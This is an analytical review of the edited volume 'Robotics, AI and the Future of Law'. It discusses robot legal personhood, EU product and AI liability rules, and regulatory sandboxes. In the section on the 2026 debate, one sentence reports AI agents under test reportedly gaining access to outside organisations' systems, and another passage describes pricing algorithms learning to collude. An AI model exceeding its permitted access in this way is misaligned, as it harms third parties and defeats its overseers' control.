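# "Robotics, AI and the Future of Law" (2018), edited by Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci, Mark Fenwick and Nikolaus Forgó

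## What is the book, and what problem do its editors set out?

*Robotics, AI and the Future of Law* (2018) collects nine chapters by legal scholars and practitioners on the problems that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) create for existing law. Its editors are three academic lawyers, Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci, Mark Fenwick and Nikolaus Forgó. Springer released the e-book on 2 November 2018 and the hardcover on 13 November. The book covers whether a robot could be a legal person, who pays when a robot hurts someone, how data protection rules apply to decisions made by software, and how regulators can keep up with products that change faster than statutes. It is 237 pages long, which is short for that range of subjects.

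The book belongs to a series, Perspectives in Law, Business and Innovation, whose general editor is Toshiyuki Kono of Kyushu University in Japan. The series is meant to publish research on innovation and law "from a Japanese and Asian perspective". According to its statement of purpose, globalisation and networked technology have changed business so much that conventional legal science is becoming obsolete, or at least needs alternatives. The premise that law is being disrupted therefore came with the series, regardless of what the contributors found. The Asian perspective is less evident in this volume, several of whose chapters are about European law.

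In their preface, Corrales and colleagues describe the volume as the joint work of three institutions: the Center of Innovation and Research at the Universidad Politécnica y Artística del Paraguay (UPAP) in Asunción, the Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law at the University of Vienna, and the Graduate School of Law at Kyushu University. They intended it for scholars, students and practitioners of technology law, and for people who build, sell or manage the technology, from cloud providers and software developers to chief executives.

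One editor came from each institution. Corrales Compagnucci, listed on the cover as Marcelo Corrales, is a technology and intellectual property lawyer who was then director of innovation and research at UPAP. He is now an associate professor at the University of Copenhagen. The university's research portal credits the book's introduction to Corrales Compagnucci, Pagallo and colleagues. Fenwick is a professor of international business law at Kyushu and works mainly on corporate crime and business regulation. Forgó has been a professor of law at Vienna since October 2017. Before that, he taught legal informatics at Leibniz University Hannover, where Corrales Compagnucci was a research associate.

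A year earlier, the three editors had edited *New Technology, Big Data and the Law* for the same series (Corrales, Fenwick and Forgó, 2017). Its twelve chapters cover data protection reform in Europe and Japan, internet intermediaries and digital evidence, with some attention to Bitcoin. The 2018 volume shifts the focus from data to the machines and programs that act on it.

Ugo Pagallo, a law professor at the University of Turin, wrote the book's introduction with the three editors and is its first author. According to the abstract of Pagallo, Corrales and colleagues (2018), *The rise of robotics & AI*, computer science, robotics and AI have developed outside "traditional organizational, ethical and regulatory systems". The four authors argue that this has reached an "inflection point" where new business models and new normative frameworks are both necessary, and they call for a more forward-looking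 approach to each. The chapter supports this argument with a short history of the technologies and ends by reviewing the other eight chapters.

That is a large claim, and it is hard to test when stated so generally. Law has adapted to railways, cars and computers, often by stretching old categories, so a sceptic may fairly ask which existing rule fails this time, and in what circumstances. European legislators thought they had found such a failure in the rules on liability for injury.

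### When a robot injures a bystander

Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a pedestrian, who falls and breaks her wrist. She has no contract with the firm that runs the robot or the firm that built it, so her claim falls under extra-contractual liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm when no contract between the parties governs it (roughly what common-law countries call tort). Ordinarily she has to prove fault, for example that the operator sent the robot out with a sensor it knew to be broken, or that the manufacturer tested it inadequately.

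Under strict liability, she does not have to prove fault. She needs to show only that she was injured and that the robot's behaviour caused the injury. European law already had a strict liability regime for defective products, under a 1985 directive, but it also required the victim to prove that the product was defective.

Now suppose that nothing was broken, and the robot had learned to swerve over thousands of trips after it left the factory. Nobody told it to swerve or foresaw that it would. It is difficult to assign fault to anyone, and the learned habit may not be a defect. In *Apples, oranges, robots*, an article separate from the book, Pagallo (2018) considers it "far from clear" whether a machine's capacity to adapt, through learning or updates, can count as a product defect.

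One possible answer is to make the robot itself liable. It would then need legal personhood, which means it could hold legal rights and duties, as humans and corporations do. The pedestrian could sue the robot, but she would recover nothing unless somebody had given it money or insurance.

The law, however, has room for a status between person and thing. Pagallo distinguishes three positions a robot might occupy. It might be a legal person. It might only be a source of responsibility for others, as an animal or a child can be, which is how the law treats the delivery robot today. Or it might have legal agenthood, the capacity to perform acts with legal effect without being a full legal person. A robot that ordered its own replacement battery, and so bound its owner to pay, would be exercising legal agenthood. Pagallo's historical example is the slave in Roman law, whom the law classed as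 a thing but who did business for a master. His modern example is the European Union, which he says acted for almost two decades without legal personhood. Someone can therefore support letting software make contracts and still reject legal personhood for robots, and Pagallo complains that much of the debate confuses the two questions.

### The European Parliament's resolution and the letter against it

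Scholars had been discussing the legal status of robots for about three decades, by Pagallo's account, when the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* reignited the debate. Parliament adopted this resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation on robots and AI, but the resolution itself did not change the law.

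In the resolution, the Parliament argues that the more autonomous robots become, the less sense it makes to regard them as simple tools of a maker, owner or user. Existing liability rules cover cases in which the harm can be traced to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it. When a robot makes its own decisions, there may be no such person. The Parliament thinks the 1985 directive would not fill this gap, because it covers only manufacturing defects that the victim can prove, and robots that learn from their own experience will behave somewhat unpredictably.

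The same resolution weakens this reasoning by acknowledging that makers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. If so, the pedestrian has someone to sue even when no one foresaw the swerve, and legislators could close the remaining gap by widening strict liability. The Parliament saw this possibility and asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and what it called a risk management approach, which places liability on whoever was in a position to minimise the risk, whether or not they were careless. It also proposed that a trainer's share of responsibility should increase with the length of the robot's training.

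Paragraph 59 then lists solutions for the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider". Owners or producers might have to take out insurance, as motorists do. A compensation fund might pay where insurance did not, and those who contributed to it might get limited liability in return. There might be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, with a public register linking each robot to its fund. Under the last and most famous item, 59(f), the most sophisticated autonomous robots could in the long run have the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", which the resolution calls electronic personality. The resolution does not specify where an electronic person would get the money, which matters much more to the pedestrian than who the defendant is. For the time being, the Parliament insisted that "the responsibility must lie with a human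 and not a robot".

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois and a member of the ethics committee of France's national research centre, wrote an open letter urging the Commission to drop the idea of legal personality for robots. In her appeal for signatures in *AI and Robotics*, Nevejans (2018) described the resolution as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots" and her letter as a fight against "this drift". By 13 April, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed. That day, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quoted the letter as saying that electronic personality would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

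The letter makes two arguments, which UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* prints in full. First, the signatories thought the proposal was wrong to assume that nobody could prove liability for the acts of a self-learning robot, an assumption they attributed to an inflated idea of what robots can do. Second, they objected to three legal models for a robot's status. Treating a robot as a natural person would give it human rights, such as dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of humans. Treating it as a corporation would not work because a corporation has people who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. A trust, in which one party manages property for another, is complex and would still ultimately need a human trustee.

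The factual argument is the stronger one. Speakers at a seminar in Utrecht that May also held that one could still trace the human involvement in what robots did, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post by a participant who later signed the letter. The post adds that the Parliament's definition of autonomy, the ability to take decisions and carry them out free of external control, is too loose for legal use, because even the Game of Life, a program that switches cells on a grid on and off by a few fixed rules, might be said to take decisions. The argument about corporations is less convincing, because the delivery robot plainly has a firm behind it, and the letter's first argument depends on there being such people to hold liable.

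Mady Delvaux, the member of the European Parliament who had drafted the report behind the resolution, replied on 13 April. According to Agence Europe, she said that the Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences. She was right about the wording of paragraph 59, which Nevejans's summary overstated. Pagallo objected instead that the letter's list of models was incomplete, because it left out registers, insurance policies and modern versions of the Roman *peculium*, a sum that a master set aside for a slave to trade with. Any of these might make a robot's dealings accountable without making the robot a person.

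The Commission did not take up the idea. Pagallo notes that its statement on AI of 25 April 2018 does not mention electronic personality. The Commission promised ethical guidelines by the end of the year and, by mid-2019, guidance on how to interpret the 1985 directive in light of new technology. The signatures continued to come in regardless, and by 8 June there were 257.

### The nine chapters

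The notes to the last chapter cite web pages consulted on 27 April 2018, two days after the Commission's statement, so at least one contributor was still working then.

After the introduction, Robert van den Hoven van Genderen asks whether the age of robots calls for a new kind of legal personhood. His chapter is by far the longest, at 41 pages. Ioannis Revolidis and Alan Dahi examine extra-contractual liability through the case of a mushroom-picking robot. Fenwick, Erik Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci ask how regulators and companies should respond to constantly changing technology. They propose dynamic regulation, in which rule-makers treat each decision as provisional and revise it as evidence arrives. Corrales Compagnucci co-wrote only this chapter and the introduction, and the views in the other seven are those of their own authors. Two chapters concern personal data. Stefanie Hänold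 examines profiling and automated decision-making, and Sam Wrigley asks how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to bots.

The remaining three chapters deal with narrower fields. In *The Rise and Regulation of Drones*, Storr and Storr (2018) ask whether European law is adapting fast enough as drones become more capable and more people fly them each year. In their abstract, they say drones are straining surveillance, privacy and aviation law, and cite past misuse as evidence that some new regulation is necessary.

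Van Uytsel's *Artificial Intelligence and Collusion* (2018) surveys a dispute among competition lawyers over whether sellers' pricing programs could coordinate on high prices. Some scholars thought the AI of the day was too primitive for this, or expected other outcomes. Others were already proposing remedies, which ranged from existing competition law to test environments for algorithms and countermeasures in software. Newer economic models have since weakened the sceptics' position. In these models, cited in *Artificial intelligence and competition law*, a survey that runs to January 2023, pricing algorithms learn to charge above the competitive price without human direction.

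Dervanović (2018), in *I, Inhuman Lawyer*, considers whether AI lawyers could exist as autonomous agents that advise and represent clients. The first obstacle is translating law into an algorithm. The chapter then turns to ethics, proposing "Fairness by Design" as a minimum standard for all AI agents and imagining how such an agent would handle King Solomon's order to divide a baby between two women who both claimed it. Dervanović concludes that the benefits of AI lawyers would be a redefined profession and cheaper access to advice and justice for people who now go without.

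## Do robots need legal personhood or a liability law of their own?

The pedestrian with the broken wrist needs to sue somebody who can pay. Two chapters bear on her case, and their positions are more similar than they first appear. Robert van den Hoven van Genderen, then director of the Center for Law and Internet at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, asks whether robots need some kind of legal personhood. Ioannis Revolidis, of the Institute for Legal Informatics in Hannover, and Alan Dahi think the law can handle robot accidents without special rules.

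### Personhood by degrees

In *Do We Need New Legal Personhood in the Age of Robots and AI?*, Van den Hoven van Genderen (2018) starts by observing that AI systems and robots increasingly do things that have legal effect. According to the chapter's abstract, he compares them with humans, with artificial persons such as corporations and states, and with animals. He asks how far free will, intelligence and consciousness matter for legal personhood. He gives no answer in the abstract, but he had given one the year before in a separate article.

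In *Robot as a Legal Entity, Legal Dream or Nightmare?*, van den Hoven van Genderen (2017) finds the argument from free will "certainly not watertight" and the argument from intelligence no stronger. He expects that virtually every robot will soon converse well enough to pass for human in the Turing test, but he denies that passing would by itself create legal responsibility. Corporations are already legal persons without having minds. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, had legal personality because trade required it. He therefore asks what a robot does, how autonomously it does it, and whether society could manage without giving it a legal status.

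He offers a formula, R = ai.mn > hi = rp, under which a need for legal personality arises when a robot's autonomous intelligence, multiplied by society's demand for it, exceeds human intelligence. Nobody could calculate the result, because intelligence and social demand have no common unit. But the multiplication clarifies his view, since it means that a brilliant robot nobody needs would score zero, while a moderately clever one might qualify if people came to depend on it.

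He also thinks personhood can come in degrees. Until 1956, Dutch married women needed their husbands' permission to perform legal acts, and courts still place people who lose their reason under guardianship. A robot might likewise have limited status, with a guardian as a "safety valve" and a certificate stating that it may perform legal acts. His main example is a care robot that runs a household, orders goods and services, and eventually carries out medical procedures.

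Van den Hoven van Genderen concedes that a robot can remain a product, with no change in its legal status, where responsibility can be traced to an existing person. He agrees with an earlier Dutch dissertation that the legal effects of an autonomous system belong to whoever decided to put it to work, and suggests that liability might vary with that person's degree of control. His case for personhood therefore depends on a prediction that responsibility will become harder to trace as systems become more autonomous and deal with one another. He also expected carmakers to stop accepting liability for their self-driving systems because of the cost, but making the car a legal person would not reduce that cost.

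In the chapter's abstract, he attributes some of the resistance to personhood to fear of a "robot uprising" and to people's belief in their own superiority. His short Robohub piece *Artificial people* (2017) makes a similar point, describing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as "motivated by fear and the desire for human control". It also proposes that an autonomous intelligent robot be "an equal partner in performing legal acts". Fear may well explain some of the opposition, but pointing to it does not answer the objections in the experts' letter of 2018, which concerned human rights and the absence of anyone to direct a robot. The guardian he proposes as a safeguard is also a form of human control.

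*Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?*, a companion chapter by van den Hoven van Genderen in another book, repeats much of the same abstract and adds the question of sentience. He asks whether AI could ever feel, or would always resemble the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. In the notes, he cites a New York appeal court's December 2014 ruling on a chimpanzee. The court quoted an earlier opinion that personhood arises from "the ascription of rights and duties", not from being human, but refused to treat the chimpanzee as a person because it cannot bear legal duties. That reasoning also makes personhood for robots harder to justify, since a robot with no money cannot meet a duty to compensate anyone.

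### The law of the horse

Revolidis and Dahi (2018), in *The Peculiar Case of the Mushroom Picking Robot*, see no need for a specific "Law of the Robot". They argue in their abstract that other areas of law have dealt successfully with the same difficulties that robots create. They also consider robots too diverse for a uniform approach to liability, and think lawyers should assess a robot by its purpose and the AI inside it by its capabilities.

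The abstract does not name those other areas, but employment is an obvious candidate. Employees learn, use their judgement and sometimes do things nobody foresaw, and their employers commonly have to pay for the harm. Van den Hoven van Genderen himself notes in his 2017 article that European tort scholars have drafted a rule on liability for "auxiliaries", which he calls an apt term for robots. He also agrees that robots are diverse, and because they range "from vacuum cleaner to sex robot", he considers a uniform legal regime impossible. He therefore favours creating several grades of legal status, whereas Revolidis and Dahi conclude that the law should adapt its existing rules.

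They draw on a dispute about internet law. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, told a conference on cyberspace that its subject risked becoming a "law of the horse". Many cases concern horse sales, horse racing or people kicked by horses, but a course that collected them would teach students less than courses on contract, property and tort, whose principles decide the cases. Easterbrook advised getting the general rules right and then applying them to computer networks.

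Lawrence Lessig, then a professor at Harvard, replied in 1999 that lawyers could learn something general from the internet. Software limits what people can do online, much as walls and locks do elsewhere, so a government can change behaviour by changing the software. In one of his examples, a shopkeeper could usually tell that a customer was a child, but a website operator could not. A ban on selling pornography to children could therefore work in shops but would fail online unless the technology changed.

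Revolidis and Dahi take something from each side. They reject both "technological insensitivity" and "technological utopianism", and hope for a "creative synthesis" of technical advances and traditional regulation. For robots, one might combine ordinary liability law with a duty to build machines that record what their sensors detected before an accident. Easterbrook would recognise the first part and Lessig the second. (The example is an illustration, not a proposal from their abstract.)

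They describe the chapter as a first effort to explore questions of method, and consider a detailed answer to the liability problem beyond the scope of a book chapter. They assume, subject to further refinement, that traditional ways of distributing risk can provide a solid framework. Basu (2020) was less confident about the law as it stood, and in a practical guide for engineers working on small farm robots referred to "the liability framework, or rather lack of it" for such machines in the EU.

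### A mushroom picker injures a walker

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Neither its facts nor its legal analysis comes from Revolidis and Dahi. A grower buys a robot to pick mushrooms in a wood, and the manufacturer keeps updating its software. Over the season, the robot learns that it can fill its basket sooner by cutting across a public footpath. One morning it knocks down a walker, who loses €20,000 in medical costs and wages. She has no contract with the grower or the manufacturer.

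| Route | Who pays | What the walker must prove | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The grower or the manufacturer, if careless | Carelessness, her injury, and that one caused the other | That party's assets or insurance |
| Strict liability of the operator | The grower, where national law has such a rule | Her injury, and that the robot caused it | The grower's assets or insurance |
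| Product liability | The manufacturer, or often the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU | A defect, her injury, and that one caused the other | That party's assets or insurance |
| Electronic personality | The robot | Whatever the law creating the status requires | A fund or insurance policy that people or companies have paid for |

A fault claim works well if, for example, the grower saw a near miss the week before and did nothing. Otherwise, the walker may not know whose conduct to investigate. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) discusses a similar accident, in which a cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. Possible causes include an attack on the robot's sensors, a compromised control unit and poor supervision by a remote operator. The poor supervision might result from a badly designed interface, in which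 case the robot's producer could also be at fault.

If the operator is strictly liable, the walker does not need to carry out that investigation. France has had a broad version of this rule since 1930, when its highest civil court held that the keeper of a thing is liable for harm it causes, without proof of fault. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" in favour of applying strict liability, the standard for dynamite users and lion tamers, to all AI harms, and argues against such a blanket rule. Revolidis and Dahi's point about diversity supports that caution, since a mushroom-picking robot and a program that recommends films do not pose the same danger.

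The European Union's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will govern products that reach the EU market, or enter service there, after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive will continue to govern older ones. Since victims can generally claim for ten years after a product's release, courts may still be applying the old rules well into the 2030s.

The new directive treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features". This largely resolves Pagallo's doubt about whether a machine's capacity to adapt could count as a defect. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the walker shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused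 the harm. It must also presume a defect, or its causal link to her injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

Ordinarily, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's release. It cannot do so if software within its control caused the defect, and being able to send updates counts as control. The manufacturer of the mushroom picker would therefore struggle to escape liability by blaming what the robot learned in the wood.

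The manufacturer might still have one defence. It is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, while it controlled the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so the manufacturer's own failure to foresee the shortcut would not be enough. But if nobody could have discovered the habit, the walker would lose, except in a country that has excluded this defence for such products. Some of the gap that worried the European Parliament in 2017 therefore remains.

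Electronic personality does not close the gap either. Suppose the law makes the robot liable and its owner has put €5,000 in its account. The walker is still €15,000 short unless an insurer, a fund or somebody behind the robot must pay the rest. If they must, she would be just as well off with a direct claim against them. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for cases where the defendant is insolvent, preferably without using public revenue, but does not require them to.

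### Making contracts without being a person

Pagallo (2018) also discusses the problem of robots running out of money in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, an article separate from the book. The title refers to Vital, a program that a Hong Kong venture capital firm appointed to its board in 2014, and Sophia, a humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017. Pagallo discusses an argument by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that giving robots legal personhood would invite two abuses. People could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and robots could violate human rights with nobody answerable once the robots' money had run out.

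Pagallo accepts that liability shields are a real danger but sees an opposite danger that everyone may escape responsibility. When many people and programs contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to say who was responsible. Some legal systems have dealt with this problem in corporations by developing ways to blame the company itself. He regards empty accounts as a practical problem that registers, insurance and supervised trials might solve.

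Pagallo's main objection is that the argument conflates legal agenthood with legal personhood. Young children have legal personhood although they cannot manage their own business affairs, and New Zealand has granted it to a river. Agenthood serves to make transactions efficient, while the law recognises humans as persons because of their dignity, consciousness and capacity to suffer, which he finds lacking in the robots of 2018. He recommends dropping the idea of full personhood for robots in the medium term, but taking new forms of agenthood seriously in contract and business law.

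He does not claim that full personhood is impossible in principle. Legislatures have granted legal personhood to many things, and he calls the choice highly political. Some scholars would limit what legislatures can choose. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) denies that a river can be a legal person, whatever a legislature declares, because a river lacks ultimate value and so cannot hold rights against others.

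Pagallo's distinction removes much of the conflict between the book's two chapters. Van den Hoven van Genderen's care robot orders groceries and hires doctors, and agenthood might be enough for that. The walker in the wood made no agreement with anyone, so the robot's capacity to make contracts doesn't help her. She needs the kind of risk distribution that Revolidis and Dahi have in mind.

### What the EU did after 2018

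In his chapter's abstract, van den Hoven van Genderen expected the European Parliament's deliberations to lead eventually to proposals in European law. They did, but robots did not gain legal personhood. Under the 2024 directive, every manufacturer is a "natural or legal person", and the robot is only a product. This outcome favours Revolidis and Dahi's position, since legislators widened an existing category instead of writing a separate law for robots. The provisions on learning, updates and technical complexity also resemble the synthesis they hoped for, although their abstract is too general to count as a prediction of any of them.

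The directive's original text covered products released after 9 December 2026, while the old directive still applied only to products released before that date, so neither would have covered products released on the day itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) fixed this by changing "9 December" to "8 December". Member states have until 9 December to pass their own laws, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

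In September 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the directive would have strengthened claimants' procedural position. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. This would have helped the walker sue a careless grower, who is not liable under product law merely for using the robot.

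According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, its internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and in October that year EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reported the formal withdrawal. Fault therefore remains largely a matter for national law, as Revolidis and Dahi might have wished, although the failure to agree on new rules does little to show that the existing ones work.

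The debate reopened in 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gained access to outside organisations' systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the protection of both people and businesses. The new directive does leave such gaps. It compensates only natural persons and excludes property and data used for professional purposes, so a company could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. A system that its developer is still testing outside the EU may also not have reached the EU market or entered service there. The company would have to rely on national law, and Revolidis and Dahi's assumption about traditional liability most needs testing in such cases.

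On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called in a plenary debate for a new AI liability act, while the centre-right replied that Europe needed less regulation. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission stood by its withdrawal. Those calling for reform wanted people and companies to be held liable. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages".

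## How do the authors want AI to be regulated?

Liability law applies after somebody gets hurt, but three of the book's chapters deal with rules that apply earlier, while a firm is testing a product or its software is making decisions about people. In *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci (2018) make the most ambitious proposal. They want regulators to try out new technology on a small scale and revise the rules as evidence arrives, and they want governments to bring startups and large companies together.

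### Regulating without a final decision

Fenwick and colleagues define AI broadly and sort it into four types. Type 1 systems react to inputs within a single task, such as reviewing loan agreements or playing chess. Type 2 systems, such as self-driving cars and chatbots, have enough memory to act sensibly in particular situations. Type 3 systems understand the thoughts and emotions that affect human behaviour. Their example is Pepper, a SoftBank robot that holds conversations. Type 4 systems are the self-aware, superintelligent machines seen in film and television.

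They define AI this widely for a practical reason. The three authors thought it would be decades before machines surpassed people, so regulators who reserved the term for Type 4 could put the subject off, even though simpler systems were already changing finance and medicine. The classification matters little after that, because no rule in the chapter depends on a system's type. Type 3 is also doubtful, since Pepper's ability to organise data into a "human-like" conversation does not show that it understands anyone's emotions.

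Fenwick and colleagues' argument depends much more on uncertainty. Regulators can estimate how likely a familiar danger is and set a rule accordingly. With new technology, the authors argue, regulators often cannot even list the possible outcomes, and by the time they understand a product it has changed. One bad response is strict control in advance, under which a firm must prove that its product is safe before selling it. The authors think regulators drift towards this to avoid criticism, and that it drives away investment and talented people. The other bad response is deregulation, which the authors call socially irresponsible because nobody knows what harm the technology may do.

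Fenwick and colleagues borrow their alternative from the French sociologist Michel Callon, who proposed "measured action" in place of final decisions. A regulator consults both experts and the public, takes a provisional measure, and leaves room to change it. For example, legislators would allow automated investment advice within limits, watch what happened, and then reconsider the rules, instead of trying to settle the matter with one statute. This is the core of dynamic regulation, and Fenwick and colleagues accept that regulators would have to abandon their "fixation on finality and legal certainty".

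They say little about the drawbacks of provisional measures. A firm that spends three years building a product needs some idea of what the law will be when it finishes, and so do the investors the authors hope to attract. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act, which it describes as a space for perpetual experimentation and therefore less stable. Provisional measures can also become hard to reverse once millions of people rely on the product.

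### The sandbox

The chapter's main example of dynamic regulation is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product on real customers with some rules relaxed. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced the first one in April 2016 for financial technology (fintech), which ranges from online lending to digital currencies.

The FCA set default terms for trials, which it could vary for each firm. A trial lasts three to six months and includes enough customers to produce statistically useful data. The firm selects customers by criteria that suit the product and must tell them beforehand about the test and any compensation. The safeguards, indicators and milestones must be clear from the start.

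Suppose a startup has written a program that tells people how to invest their savings. In a sandbox, the startup might advise 500 customers for six months and promise to compensate them for any losses from faulty advice. If the program keeps recommending risky shares to pensioners, the FCA learns this while the program has only 500 customers, and can either refuse the startup permission to expand or write a rule against the practice.

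This works best when the harm affects only people in the trial. The startup's customers agreed to take part, and money can compensate them. But a delivery robot may hit a pedestrian who never agreed to take part, and a program that writes malicious software may do damage in another country. Fenwick and colleagues do not distinguish between these cases, although their definition of AI covers all of them.

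Fenwick and colleagues answer one objection from experts in banking and finance, who told them that a sandbox merely advertises a country's openness to innovation, because regulators can usually exempt a firm from rules without one, as Australia did for some fintech companies. They reply that sandboxes generate data and get regulators, startups, established firms and consumers to learn about the technology together. This is a good reply, since an exemption alone does not oblige anyone to collect results.

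They also claim that sandboxes open technology to "democratic supervision and control". This is harder to accept, because the FCA's terms give a role to the regulator, the firm and its customers, but not to the wider public, whom Callon's idea was supposed to include.

### Did proactive regulators attract more investment?

To test their proposal, Fenwick and colleagues divided jurisdictions into two groups by how their regulators had responded to fintech. "Reactive" jurisdictions had done nothing or had regulated it only piecemeal. "Proactive" ones had at least published consultation papers or held conferences, and some had also issued guidance to firms or opened a regulatory sandbox.

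The authors then measured the yearly growth, between 2014 and 2016, in the number of fintech companies in twelve jurisdictions receiving venture capital (money invested in young companies in return for shares) for the first time. Activity slowed in many jurisdictions, but rose in six of the twelve in 2016. The authors saw some evidence that activity had slowed in reactive jurisdictions and that proactive ones, particularly those with guidance or a sandbox, had become more attractive places to start a fintech business.

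They rightly call the study small and simple and its evidence preliminary. But they still take it to suggest that regulation affects how much people invest and where companies start up, which the data cannot support. The study divides only twelve jurisdictions among several categories, so one unusual country could decide a category's result. Using growth rates makes this worse, because going from two new companies to four counts as 100% growth. The authors report no test of statistical significance and don't control for other differences between countries, such as the size of the financial sector.

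Causation could also run the other way, because a regulator with a busy fintech industry has more reason to open a sandbox. The categories are uncertain too, since American agencies illustrate both. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's exemptions are an example of fragmented, reactive regulation, while a plan by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to give fintech companies national charters is an example of proactive guidance.

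The biggest problem with the claim about sandboxes is timing. The FCA announced its scheme in April 2016, and the first group of firms entered only in the last quarter of that year, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). Investors may have responded to the announcement, but they could have learned almost nothing from the trials before the data ended.

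Finally, the test uses fintech as a proxy for AI. Only some fintech companies use AI, and a result about investment in lending and payment firms provides little evidence about how to regulate a surgical robot.

### What later studies found

Other researchers have since tested the same idea with more data. Goo and Heo (2020), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry*, used the design closest to the chapter's. They compared fintech investment before and after nine countries opened sandboxes, and used similarly competitive countries without sandboxes as a check. They report a strongly positive effect, though most of the nine countries had only a year or two of results.

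*Funding for fintechs* (2021), a study by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, used a larger sample. It found that fintech investment as a share of GDP is about 75% higher in the years after a country opens a sandbox than in the years before, controlling for the country's level of development and other economic conditions. The number of deals per person rises by almost a quarter. This is much better evidence than the chapter had, but governments may open sandboxes just as the industry is starting to grow quickly, so the sandboxes may not have caused the increase. A master's thesis by Ojeda Plasencia (2023), covering 2013 to 2021, found no significant relationship between sandboxes and fintech funding.

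Studies of individual British firms avoid some of the difficulty of comparing countries. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox and were 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. An earlier version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), found that small and young firms gained most, while firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This fits the explanation that the FCA's staff helped newcomers through the rules and that admission reassured investors who knew little about the firm.

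Hellmann and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that firms did better after entering the sandbox. They matched each firm with a similar startup outside it, which gave them 46 pairs for company size and 38 for fundraising. Sandbox firms had more employees and were somewhat more likely to raise money, but they had been ahead before they entered. This suggests that the FCA was good at picking promising firms. The samples are small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

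They did find benefits for other firms. After a company entered the sandbox, more startups appeared in its industry and more of them raised money, perhaps because they could copy the arrangement the regulator had accepted. These effects were statistically significant only at some of the intervals tested, such as two quarters later for new startups and four quarters later for fundraising.

These studies make it more likely that Fenwick and colleagues were right about investment in fintech. They don't test the rest of the case, because they measure only money, company size, patents and survival. Dynamic regulation is meant to let regulators learn, but none of the studies measures whether a regulator changed a rule because of what it had learned, or whether customers were better off.

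### Startups and large companies

Fenwick and colleagues think a region also needs a healthy innovation ecosystem, the network of startups, established firms, investors, universities and public bodies from which new businesses grow. They doubt that a lack of money is the problem, although governments hoping to build their own Silicon Valley have mostly tried to increase the supply of venture capital. They cite figures from the data company CB Insights that only 46% of acquired AI companies had ever received venture capital.

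The authors think policymakers have neglected partnerships between startups and large companies. A startup needs a large company's expertise and distribution channels, and the large company needs ideas that its own hierarchy would stifle. The authors therefore favour corporate accelerators, programmes in which a startup's founders work alongside the large company's staff.

They would prefer the company not to take shares in the startup. At that stage nobody knows what the startup is worth, and founders may fear that a corporate shareholder will limit their later choice of investors and partners. Microsoft's accelerator took no shares and did not require a startup's product to fit with its own. Governments can encourage such arrangements, as the Netherlands did with its COSTA programme, which attracted Philips, KLM and Unilever.

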